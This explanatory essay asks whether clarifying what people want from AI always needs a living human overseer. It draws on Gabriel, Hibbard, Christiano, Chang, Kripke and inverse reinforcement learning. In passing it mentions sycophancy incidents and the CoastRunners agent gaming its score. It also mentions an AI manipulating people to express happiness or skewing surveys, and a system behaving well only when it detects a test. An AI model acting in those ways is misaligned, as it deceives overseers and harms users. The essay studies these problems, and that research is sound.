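# Whether clarifying what people want from AI always needs a human in the loop

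## What the circularity objection says

Value specification means stating what an AI system should aim at. The statement may be a set of rules, a reward function (a rule that gives each outcome or action a score, which the system tries to maximize), a collection of examples, or a procedure for finding the aim later. Engineers distinguish this from validation, which means making sure that the stated aim is the one that users, developers or society need. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a review of open problems in the field, expresses validation as the question "did I build the right system?"

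A human in the loop is a living person whose judgement developers or users consult while they design, train, check or use a system. Nobody can review every decision of a system that makes thousands an hour, so researchers would like to automate what they safely can. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists designing proxies for human overseers, built from human feedback and demonstrations, as a key challenge.

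The circularity objection is that a specification of what people want from AI can never be produced fully automatically, because only human judgement could show that the procedure had got it right. The argument sounds obvious, and it is easy to read too much into it. The claim that somebody must go on asking living people is stronger than the claim that people must contribute something to the specification.

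### Instructions, intentions, preferences and values

The simplest problem in working out what people want is that they sometimes word an instruction wrongly. The Symbolics Lisp Machine, an old computer for programmers, had a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". A former user recalls in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* that a programmer who got an error could type DWIM, and the machine would try to work out the intended command. It succeeded surprisingly often. But it only had to recover a small command that the programmer would recognise at once.

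Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things "what I mean" can cover. A system might follow a person's instructions literally, but the result may not be what the person wanted. King Midas got what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, and an artificial player of the racing game CoastRunners, rewarded for its score, went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A system might instead follow what the person intended by the instruction, though people also intend foolish and harmful things. Or it might follow revealed preferences, the preferences people show in their behaviour. Gabriel objects that addicts choose what harms them, some people have preferences about how others should conduct their private lives, and people who have had little to hope for may learn to want little. Behaviour also gives almost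 no evidence of what people want in emergencies, because people rarely face them.

To avoid these faults, a designer could aim at informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if they were rational and had the facts. This puts a corrective filter between the person and the system, and somebody has to choose the filter. The designer could instead aim at the person's interests, such as health, education and social relationships, which are good for them whether or not they ask for them. Gabriel favours aiming at values, so that the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that. Of these targets, only values take into account that theft can be wrong even when it serves a person's interests. He grants that in practice a system could align only with people's beliefs about value.

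The choice of target affects how anyone could check the result. A person who gave an instruction can compare what the system did with the words of the instruction. When the target is what that person would want if they knew all the facts, nobody, including that person, has the standard to check against.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, ran into the same difficulty in 2018 while trying to define alignment narrowly. On his definition, an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. The definition concerns motive, so A is still aligned if it buys apples in the mistaken belief that H prefers them to oranges. Christiano added that "what H wants" is "even more problematic" than "trying", and that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem. He expected an aligned system to help with this. It should decide whether to ask H about apples and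 oranges by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be. On this picture a human is in the loop, but the machine decides when to consult them and can decide badly.

### An example: sorting a dead parent's letters

A woman's father dies and leaves nine boxes of letters. She doesn't have time to read them all, so she scans the pages and asks an AI assistant to sort them into letters to keep, offer to relatives or throw away. She tells it to keep whatever is personal and discard whatever is business.

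The assistant does this and puts her father's forty years of correspondence with a seed merchant in the discard pile. She checks a few of the letters and finds that, below the orders for beans, her father and the merchant had been writing to each other about their marriages, so she wants to keep them. She also looks at the love letters, which she had been certain of keeping. She finds that her father did not write them to her mother, and she would rather not own them.

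She had not misstated her wishes. *The Human at the Console* contains the same story about software: an engineer builds what the user described, the user says on delivery day that it is not what they wanted, and neither has lied. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a general reason. Most human values are implicit, ambiguous and dependent on context, so programmers cannot write them explicitly into a machine.

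Perhaps she had cared about her father's friendships all along, and reading the letters only brought this out. In that case, an assistant that knew her well enough might have predicted her choice without her. Or perhaps she formed the preference only when she read the letters that afternoon. An assistant might still have predicted what she would say, but there was not yet a preference for it to discover. Most technical work does not account for this second possibility. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, existing approaches assume that a person has fixed, stable and consistent preferences.

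The order of reading matters too. If the assistant had put the love letters on top, she might have closed the boxes and sincerely told it to throw everything away.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the objection runs as follows.

1. A specification is correct only if it matches what people want.
2. No record of what people want exists apart from human judgement, that is, apart from what people say, choose and approve of when they think it over.
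3. An automated procedure for finding out what people want is therefore correct only if its results agree with human judgement.
4. The procedure's own report that they agree is one more result, and it needs the same check.
5. So no such procedure can vouch for itself, and the assurance has to come, at some point, from human judgement.

The objection depends mostly on step 2. A thermometer maker can test a new instrument in melting ice, because the ice melts at the same temperature whatever the instrument reads. According to step 2, there is no similarly independent way to check an account of what people want.

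*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) explains that many different sets of values are consistent with any given behaviour, so an observer needs some further assumption to infer people's values from what they do. Gabriel considered systems that learn values from data instead of receiving them as written principles. Such a system could imitate a moral expert, extract preferences from the conduct of large numbers of people, or evolve many artificial agents in a simulated society and keep the most moral ones. In each case, he argued, the question of what to align with "returns in different guises". It becomes the question of who the expert is, whether the data includes the behaviour of sociopaths, or by what criterion one agent is more moral than another. His argument rests on the distinction between facts and values, since a complete account of what people do and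 believe would not settle what a system ought to do if the people could be mistaken.

Large language models are a more tempting candidate, because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing about what people want. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* is part of a dispute over what their competence proves. One side holds that getting a machine to understand common sense turned out to be fairly easy, and that people who expected otherwise should change their minds. The other side, which includes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that the hard part was always making a system care about what it understands. Neither position does much to weaken step 2. A model that predicts well what people mean is useful evidence about human judgement, but it got that ability from human writing, and somebody has to compare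 its predictions with what people think before calling them good.

Step 1 is also open to challenge. If the right target is a person's interests, doctors and economists can measure some of them, such as nutrition and schooling, without asking anyone's opinion of the result. But somebody still had to judge that nutrition and schooling count as interests, and how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

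### Two early statements

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, described a version of the problem in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book he first released in 2014: "Learning human values requires powerful AI, but ethical AI requires knowledge of human values" (Hibbard, 2015). He called this a chicken-and-egg problem.

Hibbard argued that people cannot write their values down. He cited experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and handed over the chosen one, but sometimes secretly handed over the other instead. Many of the men then explained why they had picked a face they had actually turned down. Hibbard concluded that no list of rules could adequately describe human values. He compared the problem to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real usage had overtaken programs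 built on linguists' rules. But learning values this way takes a powerful learner, which may be dangerous if it doesn't already have the right values.

Hibbard's difficulty is about what must come first, and he proposed to solve it by splitting the system in two. The first part cannot act. It only observes people and builds a model of the world that includes a model of each person. The second part chooses and takes actions, presenting possible futures to the modelled people and asking each to rate them between 0 and 1. This may well solve the problem of order, but it does not address steps 3 and 4, because it depends on the modelled people answering as the real ones would and cannot establish that they do.

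The second statement, from an internet forum, is closer to the objection itself. In *Updating Utility Functions*, Skalse and Shovelain described someone who can talk and reason about human values but cannot define them or give a method for finding them. If you showed this person a set of candidate utility functions (formulas that score outcomes by how good they are), they might not be able to tell whether any of them was right. They are not sure they could recognise a correct method either. Yet they still mean something by "human values". Skalse and Shovelain called this a puzzle of reference and wondered what about human thought or language makes such reference possible.

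The puzzle supports the objection, since it describes a target that no one has written down. It also makes it harder to answer the objection by adding a person, because if people cannot reliably recognise a correct method, their approval of one does not show that it is correct. The men with the photographs are a small example of this. The five steps establish at most that assurance must come from human judgement, without guaranteeing that human judgement can provide it.

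Skalse and Shovelain suggested that a designer could point to human values through a process that produces better and better estimates of them, and tell the system to aim at whatever the process would eventually settle on. They conceded that the designer would still need to be confident that this end point was the intended one. A commenter on the forum said that the hardest part of the problem was now hidden inside the process.

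### Three different circles

People who call value specification circular may mean that the definition of the target is circular, that the checking is circular, or that the system influences the judge. These complaints call for different answers.

The objection applies first to definition. If a designer tells a system to do whatever a wise and good person would approve of, the system has to know which people are wise and good, and that is a large part of what it was supposed to find out. *AI alignment at which abstraction level* contains a similar complaint about some proposals for indirect normativity, which means specifying values by a procedure for finding them instead of listing them. The complaint is that versions that try not to put human values at the centre seem to assume that the problem of specifying human morality is already solved.

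A description can mention human judgement without being viciously circular. "The letters she would keep if she read them all" clearly describes a pile of letters and tells you how to find out which letters are in it. You can understand it without knowing which letters those are, just as you can understand "the height of the tallest person in this room" without measuring anyone. *Human AI complementarity a goal for amplified oversight* says that a human value must by definition be one that humans actually hold. Even if that is right, it makes human judgement part of the subject matter, which is not viciously circular unless someone must already have the answer to determine whose judgement counts, or under what conditions.

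Steps 3 and 4 apply to checking. The woman could have a second assistant audit the first, and a third audit the second. If all three share the belief that a letter about beans is business, neither audit will find a problem.

This problem arises in real evaluations. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) scores language models on how well they fit a constitution, here a written description of a system of values. Each model judges the answers that other models give in many scenarios, and an algorithm combines the judgements into a weighted average. No person rates the answers, but the constitution comes from outside, and the scores measure fit to it as the models interpret it. The scores don't measure whether it was the right constitution, and a misreading shared by all the models would carry over into them. Models with different faults will disagree, and a developer can look for problems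 where they do. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, unless there is some other reason to think their errors are independent.

The other option is to have people do the check. *Values in the Wild* (2025) describes an automated method for extracting the values that appear in real conversations with a language model. Human annotators reviewed a sample of its output and agreed with it in 98.8% of cases for the AI's values, 93.8% for the human users' values and 90.0% for the type of response the AI gave. This agreement is high, but it is measured against step 2's standard, and how anyone knows that the annotators were right remains an open question. The annotators' judgements were also not wholly independent, because they could see the program's answer and reasons on the screen. Two careful people rarely write down exactly the same list of values, so the researchers did not require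 a match. They told the annotators to think of the values they would have named, and then to judge whether the program's list covered these and whether its written reasoning made sense.

A related worry is that the system will influence the judgement it consults. In 2001 Hibbard proposed that AI systems learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language and take it as their reward. He later saw that such a system might earn the most reward by altering people so that they expressed more happiness. Skalse and Shovelain noticed a milder form of the problem, which is that if the process for finding human values includes a survey, the AI could probably affect the results.

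According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, failures of specification and validation have already led to incidents among users, including ones related to sycophancy (a system's habit of flattering people and agreeing with them), psychosis and suicide. A sycophantic system can score well because developers often collect ratings from the people it flatters.

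Hibbard's remedy was to rate possible futures by the values people hold now, so that the system gains nothing by changing those values. But he recognized that human values develop, and that people would think it a catastrophe to live under a machine that enforced the prejudices of an earlier century. He therefore wanted the system to relearn human values at intervals. Each time, however, it would be learning from people who had been living with it since the last time.

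More checking does not remove an AI system's influence on what people want, since the checkers may be under the same influence. Even a perfectly clear definition of what people want offers no protection if the system can change what they want.

### Where a person can stand

If all five steps are sound, they show that human judgement has to come in at some point. They do not establish when, whose judgement it must be, or whether that person must still be available. For example, a will settles who gets the house according to the wishes of someone who can no longer be consulted. Sometimes the wording does not cover what has happened and a court has to step in, but many estates are settled without one.

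The phrase "human in the loop" covers several arrangements, which obscures these differences. Chang's *Human in the Loop!* lists some of them. A person may have to start an autonomous weapon, or may be able to abort what it has decided to do, which some call being "on the loop". A learning system that is uncertain about its reward function may learn it by observing people or interacting with them. Or a person may enter the weights that a program gives to different factors. These people do quite different jobs, and it helps to sort the jobs by stage.

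In design, people decide what the system is for and whose wishes count. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) divides the task of aligning AI with human values into eliciting values from people, reconciling those values into a single target, and training a model on the target. The first two belong mostly to design. Reconciling is a separate task because people disagree, and someone has to choose a rule for settling the disagreement, such as a vote or an average. In training, people supply the demonstrations, ratings or ordinary behaviour that the system learns from. In checking, they compare what the system does with what they think it should have done. In use, they give instructions, answer the system's questions and stop it when it goes wrong.

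A person can be involved at one of these stages without being involved in the others. The company that sells the letter-sorting assistant might have paid several hundred people to rate sample sortings, tested the product on fifty families and then disbanded both groups. Human judgement would have entered in design, training and checking. The assistant could then sort the nine boxes without asking the woman anything, which would be consistent with all five steps.

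To show that she must be there, one has to add a premise, such as that her wants were unformed until she read the letters, that they differ from those of the fifty families, or that they will have changed by next year. Each of these may be true, and evidence can bear on each, but they are claims about her that do not follow from the circularity of checking. Another argument is that people can infer preferences only with the help of assumptions that observation cannot provide. It has the same gap, because it shows that somebody must supply the assumptions but leaves open whether they must keep supplying them.

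## The view that people must stay because they define what they want

Anyone who thinks living people must stay in the loop has to close this gap, and there are four main ways to try. One can argue that human values are by definition the values humans hold, that people partly make their values by choosing, that no written rule settles how it should be applied, or that people have a right to decide what they want. These arguments can be tested by imagining a machine that has read everything people ever said about what they want, has watched everything they did, and now asks them nothing more. If the machine would still lack something, the argument supports keeping living people in the loop. Otherwise it shows only that human judgement is the standard.

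### Values as what people hold

In December 2024, Sophie Bridgers, Rishub Jain, Rory Greig and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind published a post about how people and AI systems could share the work of checking other AI systems. AI models increasingly do work too complex for a person to judge unaided, and other models can rate it instead. The four researchers favoured combining human and AI raters, which their team also tried in an experiment. They expected people to keep an advantage in judging human values. Most questions require measurement to find out whether a person or a machine judges better, but on human values, they wrote, people are "definitionally more accurate". They also thought AI was unlikely to be able to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them.

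Charlie Steiner, who writes about alignment, disagreed in the comments. He argued that people's answers do not give direct access to what they want. The same person answers differently in different settings, and may disown an answer when asked about it. If people were always right about their values, they would have to be right both when they gave the answer and when they disowned it. They may even trust some other process, perhaps an AI, more than they trust themselves.

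Bridgers replied for the group and distinguished definitional from empirical accuracy. Empirical accuracy is how well a given group of people, in given conditions, can state their values or judge what those values imply. Hurry, inexperience, bad incentives or a badly chosen measure can all lower it. Definitional accuracy comes from the requirement that humans actually hold a value for it to count as a human value. On this view, an action that nobody would endorse, even in the best conditions for judging, does not accord with human values. The woman with the nine boxes showed poor empirical accuracy when she told her assistant to discard anything related to business, but only her wishes could determine whether the sorting was right.

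Bridgers conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word. She wrote that it would have been better to say that humans are by definition the source of information about human values. Steiner agreed.

He could agree because the definitional claim, put this way, does not require anyone to ask people anything. Under this claim, a specification has to match what people endorse, but how to find that out is left open. Dictionaries are similar. A word belongs to English only if English speakers use it, but a dictionary editor can learn how they use it from printed quotations, without asking them, and most entries stay right for decades. The editor still cannot overrule the speakers, and cannot learn about new slang from quotations printed before it appeared.

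Taken literally, the claim also rules out very little, because among some eight billion people, someone would endorse almost any conduct. A stricter version would have to specify whose endorsement counts and under what conditions they must give it, and identifying the best conditions is itself a hard problem.

The case for a living judge rests on two predictions that the group added to the definition. They expected human values to keep changing, so that any record of them goes out of date, as a dictionary does. They also warned that a system might drift, or might behave well when it detects a test and differently afterwards. Both predictions are plausible, but they call for repeated checks more than constant supervision. The group accepted this. Bridgers wrote that later human input could be more limited if an evaluation showed that a system had learned people's values accurately. She added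 that their argument concerned training, evaluation and monitoring more than the decisions a system makes in use.

### A constitution for people to review

Bridgers gave the example of a developer who wants a constitution for an AI system to follow. Carefully selected and trained people answer a series of questions and deliberate about them. The AI turns their answers into a draft constitution and works out what actions the draft would lead to in different scenarios. The people review the proposal. Where they disagree with it, they may discover a value the AI missed, or a trade-off or exception they had not mentioned. They write criticisms, and the AI revises the draft. The AI can also object when a criticism contradicts another criticism or an earlier answer, and the people then have to re-examine their reasoning.

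The people in this example help shape the result as well as approve it. Someone who says that an assistant should always tell the truth may not think of surprise parties until a scenario includes one. Nobody had mentioned that exception in their answers, so a machine working from the answers alone could easily have left it out.

Steiner summed up the plan as trying to make people more accurate because they are inaccurate, and he thought it would fail. People are inconsistent even in settings that most of us would call neutral. Their conclusions shift with how an argument is framed and what they have read, which is hard to reconcile with a single scale of accuracy. Some people may also regard their snap judgements as an important part of being human, and a procedure that trained those judgements out of them would remove some of what it was meant to record. Steiner preferred to have AI learn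 an account of human values that holds up despite people's inconsistency and disagreement. He added that if an AI system could predict what a review committee would conclude, the committee would not need to meet.

His objection applies to the drafted constitution, because the AI words the draft, presents the scenarios and pushes back on only some criticisms. The same panel might sincerely approve a different constitution if it saw the scenarios in a different order.

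Bridgers asked in return how anyone would know that the AI had learned such an account, or that its predictions were accurate. Finding out would take some form of human input. This is the circularity objection again, and it is a fair answer to Steiner's proposal, but it does not make the panel's judgements more reliable. If framing can sway the panel's verdict on a constitution, it can also sway its verdict on the AI's account of human values. The exchange leaves a good case for collecting judgements from many people in varied conditions and examining where a change of conditions changes the answer, and a weaker one for trusting what a single panel approved on one occasion.

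### Values that people make by choosing

Dictionary editors can work from old quotations because the usage they describe already exists. Ruth Chang, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Human in the Loop!*, thinks that in some choices what people want is not yet settled, so it can't be found in past records.

*Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) begins with an example in which one dessert is neither better than another, nor worse, nor equally good. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie. If the sorbet and the plain pie were equally good, the pie with cream would have to taste better to you than the sorbet. Yet you may reasonably find that it doesn't, so the sorbet and the plain pie are not equally good. Chang uses desserts because people have authority over what tastes better to them at the moment, which makes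 it hard to blame the result on missing information.

She calls this relation parity. Two options are on a par when they have very different qualities but lie in the same neighbourhood of value overall, and they remain comparable. For instance, a slice of pie and a bowl of sorbet are on a par, but a generous slice of pie is better than a thimbleful of sorbet.

Choices between careers often have this form. Philosophy may promise intellectual excitement and law financial security, and a somewhat higher salary for lawyers need not settle the choice. On Chang's account, when the reasons that the options themselves supply do not settle a choice, a person can create a new reason by committing to something. Someone who commits to intellectual excitement, as people commit to a spouse or a cause, may then have most reason to become a philosopher when they did not before.

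In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, Chang (2021) explains to a general audience what this means for AI. Developers assume that the values in a choice already exist and only need to be found. If people create some of those values while deciding, then observing their behaviour will not fully reveal them. Software that ranks options by a single score has a related fault, because it can only rank one option above another or treat them as tied. Chang wants such software to also recognise hard choices and return them to a person.

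Chang does not want people to decide everything. In *Human in the Loop!* she doubts that anyone could confine machines to giving advice, and accepts that they will go on making choices for us. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project she leads that applies the idea to recruitment, among other things. When two candidates present a hard choice, the program flags it. The hiring committee then decides which values matter most in that case, and its answer changes how the program treats later candidates. The project was to last a year and use simplified models, so it is better evidence of what Chang has in mind than of whether the idea would work in a large company.

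Chang's argument is the strongest of the four for a living judge, because even a machine that has read everything can't find a value that doesn't exist yet. Suppose it correctly forecasts that the woman will commit to keeping the seed merchant's letters. Until she does, keeping them is no better than throwing them out, so a machine that already records that she values them more is wrong. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, Chang maintains that no machine, however sophisticated, can make such commitments for us. She compares relying on AI to obeying well-meaning parents in everything. The career and spouse they pick for you may not be bad, but you become the version of yourself that they wanted.

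People do not always use this power, however. The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reports Chang's example of a person who drifts into a relationship with Harry without committing to a life with him. For that person, Harry is no better than Tom or Dick. How often people drift is an empirical question, but if they drift through most of their hard choices, they create few new values in making them, and a machine that chose for them would misrepresent them less than Chang's argument suggests.

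The argument also depends on the options in hard choices being on a par. Chang holds that when two options are incomparable, or when a vague concept leaves it indeterminate which is better, one may flip a coin, which a machine can do as well as a person. When the options are on a par, she thinks nothing in the options themselves could justify a coin toss. She therefore has to show that the options in hard choices are comparable. Her main argument, roughly, starts with a great composer and a sculptor so bad that the composer is plainly the better artist. If the sculptor improves in many small steps, she argues, no single step could make the two incomparable, so they remain comparable even when the sculptor has become great.

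Boot, another philosopher, rejects the premise about small steps and takes cases like the sorbet to support incomparability. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "is comparable with" is vague, and that arguments by small steps are unreliable with vague expressions. For example, removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. If either critic is right, Chang needs another reason for ruling out a coin flip.

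Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives an argument for this view that does not depend on parity. Wang calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal, whether or not they can be compared. An example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Tossing a coin would be inappropriate there, because the student remakes himself by deliberating until he prefers one course, and a coin cannot do that for him. Wang accepts a coin toss for a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

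Records of past choices are poor evidence, as the holiday example shows. Someone who bought a plane ticket to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and deliberated until they preferred Lisbon, and the ticket is the same in each case. Wang grants that developers could in principle train a system to predict how people respond to hard choices, but expects the data to be poor, because few people can reliably tell an incommensurable choice from one where they are indifferent or unsure.

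A system may be able to detect hard choices itself, so that nobody has to watch until one comes up. Wang suggests giving the system several scoring formulas with slightly different weights, such as one that gives more weight to architecture and another that gives more to low prices. If every formula picks the same city, the choice is easy. If they disagree, and still disagree after a small improvement to one city, the system treats the choice as hard. Wang has not tested this idea.

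Even when a system has identified a hard choice, it cannot always wait for a person to decide. A self-driving car might meet many hard choices on one journey, and Wang points out that asking the driver each time would defeat the car's purpose and could cause accidents. People can settle some hard choices in advance. Wang describes work by Bertsimas and colleagues on allocating donated livers. Sharing organs over a wider area helps the sickest patients, but it means longer transport and more risk to the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules and showed which ones were worse than another rule in some respect and better in none. They left the choice among the remaining rules to policy-makers. Once the policy-makers have chosen a rule, it ranks the patients for each liver automatically, so nobody has to repeat the value judgement each time.

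A policy like this raises the question of whose commitment counts. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends Chang's ideas to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power, and treats settling a hard choice among them as a political matter. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) agree that robots lack the power to commit, but they are not sure that a commitment by a robot's designer or user can make up for this when the robot works autonomously.

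### Rules that do not settle their own application

Suppose people have made their hard choices and written down the results. Someone, or some machine, still has to apply the words.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to write out the even numbers. When told to keep adding two after 1000, the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and thinks this continues the series in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can misapply the explanation too. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) presents this as a regress in which rules need further rules to govern them, and so on.

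The philosopher Saul Kripke developed the point in 1982. As *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises his argument, no finite record of how someone has applied a rule determines how they must apply it next. If you have never added a number as large as 57, your past sums fit addition, but they fit equally well a rule that matches addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 for everything else.

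Rules for machines have the same weakness. According to *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021), a highly advanced machine may find a new interpretation of its rules that is valid but that people disapprove of. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that people may write vague or conflicting principles in AI constitutions, and that even well-written principles can lead to different interpretations in different contexts. Either way, the inconsistency passes into the model's training signal. The panel in Bridgers's example does better than one that approves only a text, because it also sees what the text would mean in various scenarios, but those scenarios are also a finite record.

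Kripke's own answer was that an application of a rule is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction, regardless of what happens inside the person applying it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) contrasts the ongoing correction that speakers face with the benchmarks used to test AI models, which are unchanging records of judgements about fixed cases. This contrast seems to support the need for a living judge, since the machine that has read everything would have the whole record but no one to correct it.

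The argument makes correctness depend on a community, but the human in the loop is usually one person or a few. If nothing in a person's head fixes the correct application of a rule, that is true of the reviewer too. A community can also sustain a rule without anyone consulting it. People don't ask others whether a pocket calculator has added correctly, but on Kripke's account its answers are right because people who add would correct it if it gave wrong ones. Those people must exist and be able to object, but they need not check each sum. How often someone has to check depends on the rule. Words like "harmful" and "fair" need more attention than addition because people disagree about them and new cases keep arising. Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein is also controversial, and philosophers who think some fact about meaning does fix a rule's next application will not accept that correctness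 depends on the community.

Economists and lawyers know a similar problem with contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) explains that the ideal would be a complete contingent contract, which specifies what to do in every possible circumstance. Real contracts are usually incomplete, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think they may have to be.

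Suppose the woman pays a firm to clear her father's house. The contract covers the furniture, the carpets and the date. One of the men finds a wedding ring behind the wardrobe. The contract contains nothing about rings, but he knows he should hand the ring over, and a court would probably find against him if he kept it. His employer could write a short contract because custom, law and ordinary decency guide him on what it leaves out, but they don't guide a machine that follows only its reward function.

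This is a good reason not to treat any written specification as complete, but it does not show that someone must ask the woman about the ring. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can replicate how people connect an incomplete contract to the rules and customs around it. If the research succeeded, a robot clearing the house would put the ring aside without anyone telling it to. Human norms would still be the standard, and people would have to maintain them, since a machine could not follow customs that no longer existed.

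### Who has the right to decide

Someone could believe that a machine has people's values exactly right and still object if it acts on them without being asked. Bridgers and her co-authors touched on this when they told Steiner they were hesitant to assume AI knows best and ignore people who disagree.

Paul Christiano put it more fully in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a forum discussion of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded. The work aimed to get AI models to report what they know, so that people could judge whether a proposed action was good. A commenter worried that a system might satisfy wants that people have but would rather not have, such as a wish to hurt others to get ahead. Christiano answered that the solution he was working on "isn't a substitute for people deciding how they want to reflect" and what they value. He expected that AI might take part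 in that process, but he thought people should determine when and how, rather than have to accept whatever competition between developers did to their values. Every proposal he had seen for replacing ordinary moral deliberation with AI seemed really bad to him. He wrote that he would be happy if AI gave people the time and safety to work out what they want and kept their options open meanwhile.

Rohin Shah, one of Bridgers's co-authors, took a similar view in a comment on an essay about what AI systems should aim at. He preferred indirect approaches, by which he meant leaving the question to future humans rather than building a particular method of finding values into the machine. In one sequence he sketched, developers first make powerful AI systems that can work out and serve the values of almost any operator. Everyone gets one, scarcity ends, and people then work out together what they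 care about as a society.

The essay's author replied that leaving things to future humans is also a method, though a less specified one, and that somebody has to decide how the handover works. Shah agreed in an abstract sense, but thought the decision could be as slight as doing nothing and letting future humanity settle the matter. This may underestimate what is involved in his own sketch, in which every person gets a powerful AI system. That is a large decision about who has power over whom, and people would have to make it before anyone had done the philosophy.

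Only living people can exercise a right to decide, so the machine that has read everything could not satisfy that right by being correct, just as a pollster who could predict every vote would not have elected anyone. But the right gives us no reason to think that the machine's account of human values is mistaken, so it does not strengthen the circularity objection. It also protects bad decisions. Christiano's commenter pointed out that some people would resist any attempt to rid them of the wish to hurt others, and letting them decide for themselves may leave that wish in place.

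A person can also exercise the right by delegating the decision. If the woman tells her assistant to sort the remaining boxes as it thinks best, it respects her choice by doing so without asking her again, as long as she can change her mind before the recycling van comes.

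## The view that a limited set of human assumptions is enough

On a second view of the circularity objection, people have to give a machine the rule for telling their wishes from their mistakes, but only once. Even someone who tells the machine to do as it thinks best relies on it to make this distinction. People supply a limited set of assumptions about what counts as a preference, and the machine works out the rest by observing them. A mathematical proof supports the claim that people must supply something, but the claim that a limited set is enough has weaker support.

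### Why behaviour fits any set of wants

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a person's reward function from what the person does. Most of them assume that people choose the best available action, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic errors. They plan badly, forget things and give in to temptation, so the machine has to work out both what a person wants and, at the same time, how the person gets from wanting to acting.

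Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, favor the machine by assuming that it knows a person's policy π perfectly from the start. A policy is a complete account of what she would do in every situation, so the machine can already predict everything she will do. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so the planner contains all of her good sense and biases. A planner and a reward function fit her if p(R) = π.

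Even so, it cannot recover R, because any reward function fits the person's behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. The machine may therefore do her a great deal of harm by acting on the wrong reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measured this harm as regret, the gap between the best result the machine could have achieved, judged by her real reward function, and the result it did achieve. Using a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, they showed that whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its regret at least half the maximum possible.

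Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem, although it often helps scientists choose among explanations that fit the same data. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but if the points lie on a straight line, the line is probably the right choice. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying p to R in any pair that fits gives the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a programmer who has the policy can turn it into several absurd pairs with a few extra lines of code, so the absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also gives a pair that fits and adds only two minus signs to the program, so simplicity cannot distinguish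 what a person wants from its opposite.

They conjectured, with reasons, that the sensible pair is more complicated than the absurd ones, but they did not prove it. A sensible account has to state how strong each bias is and explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results also hold only for what they called reasonable programming languages, because someone could always invent a language in which the sensible pair is one character long, though only by already knowing the sensible pair.

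### A dieter eats cake

Suppose a woman only ever faces two situations: someone offers her cake, or someone asks whether she is dieting. Her policy is to eat the cake and to say that she is dieting. At least four explanations fit this policy.

| Explanation | Reward for eating / declining | Reward for saying yes / no | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants cake and acts rationally | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Picks the higher reward |
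| She wants nothing and acts by reflex | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Ignores the rewards and returns her policy |
| She wants to avoid cake and always errs | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Picks the lower reward |
| She wants to be slim and weakens near cake | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | Picks the higher reward, but the lower one when cake is in front of her |

The first three rows are the absurd pairs from the proof. The third is odder than it looks, because it implies that she would also rather not tell people she is dieting, and that she fails at this too. Most people would choose the last row, but all four predict the same behaviour.

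Watching a person for longer does not settle what she wants. If she buys a lock for her refrigerator, she may mean to diet, she may be acting rationally because she enjoys buying locks, she may be buying it by reflex, or she may not want a lock and be buying one by mistake. Asking her has the same problem, because her answer is also behavior that can be explained in several ways.

To decide whether a woman who says she is dieting but eats cake wants the cake, the machine needs a premise such as "what people say when calm is a better guide to their wants than what they do when tempted". It would then treat what she said as rational and eating the cake as a lapse. Someone who thinks people reveal what they want only when they have to give something up for it would conclude the opposite. Both premises are plausible. A woman who grew up hearing that her appetite was shameful may calmly say she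 is dieting and still be better off eating the cake.

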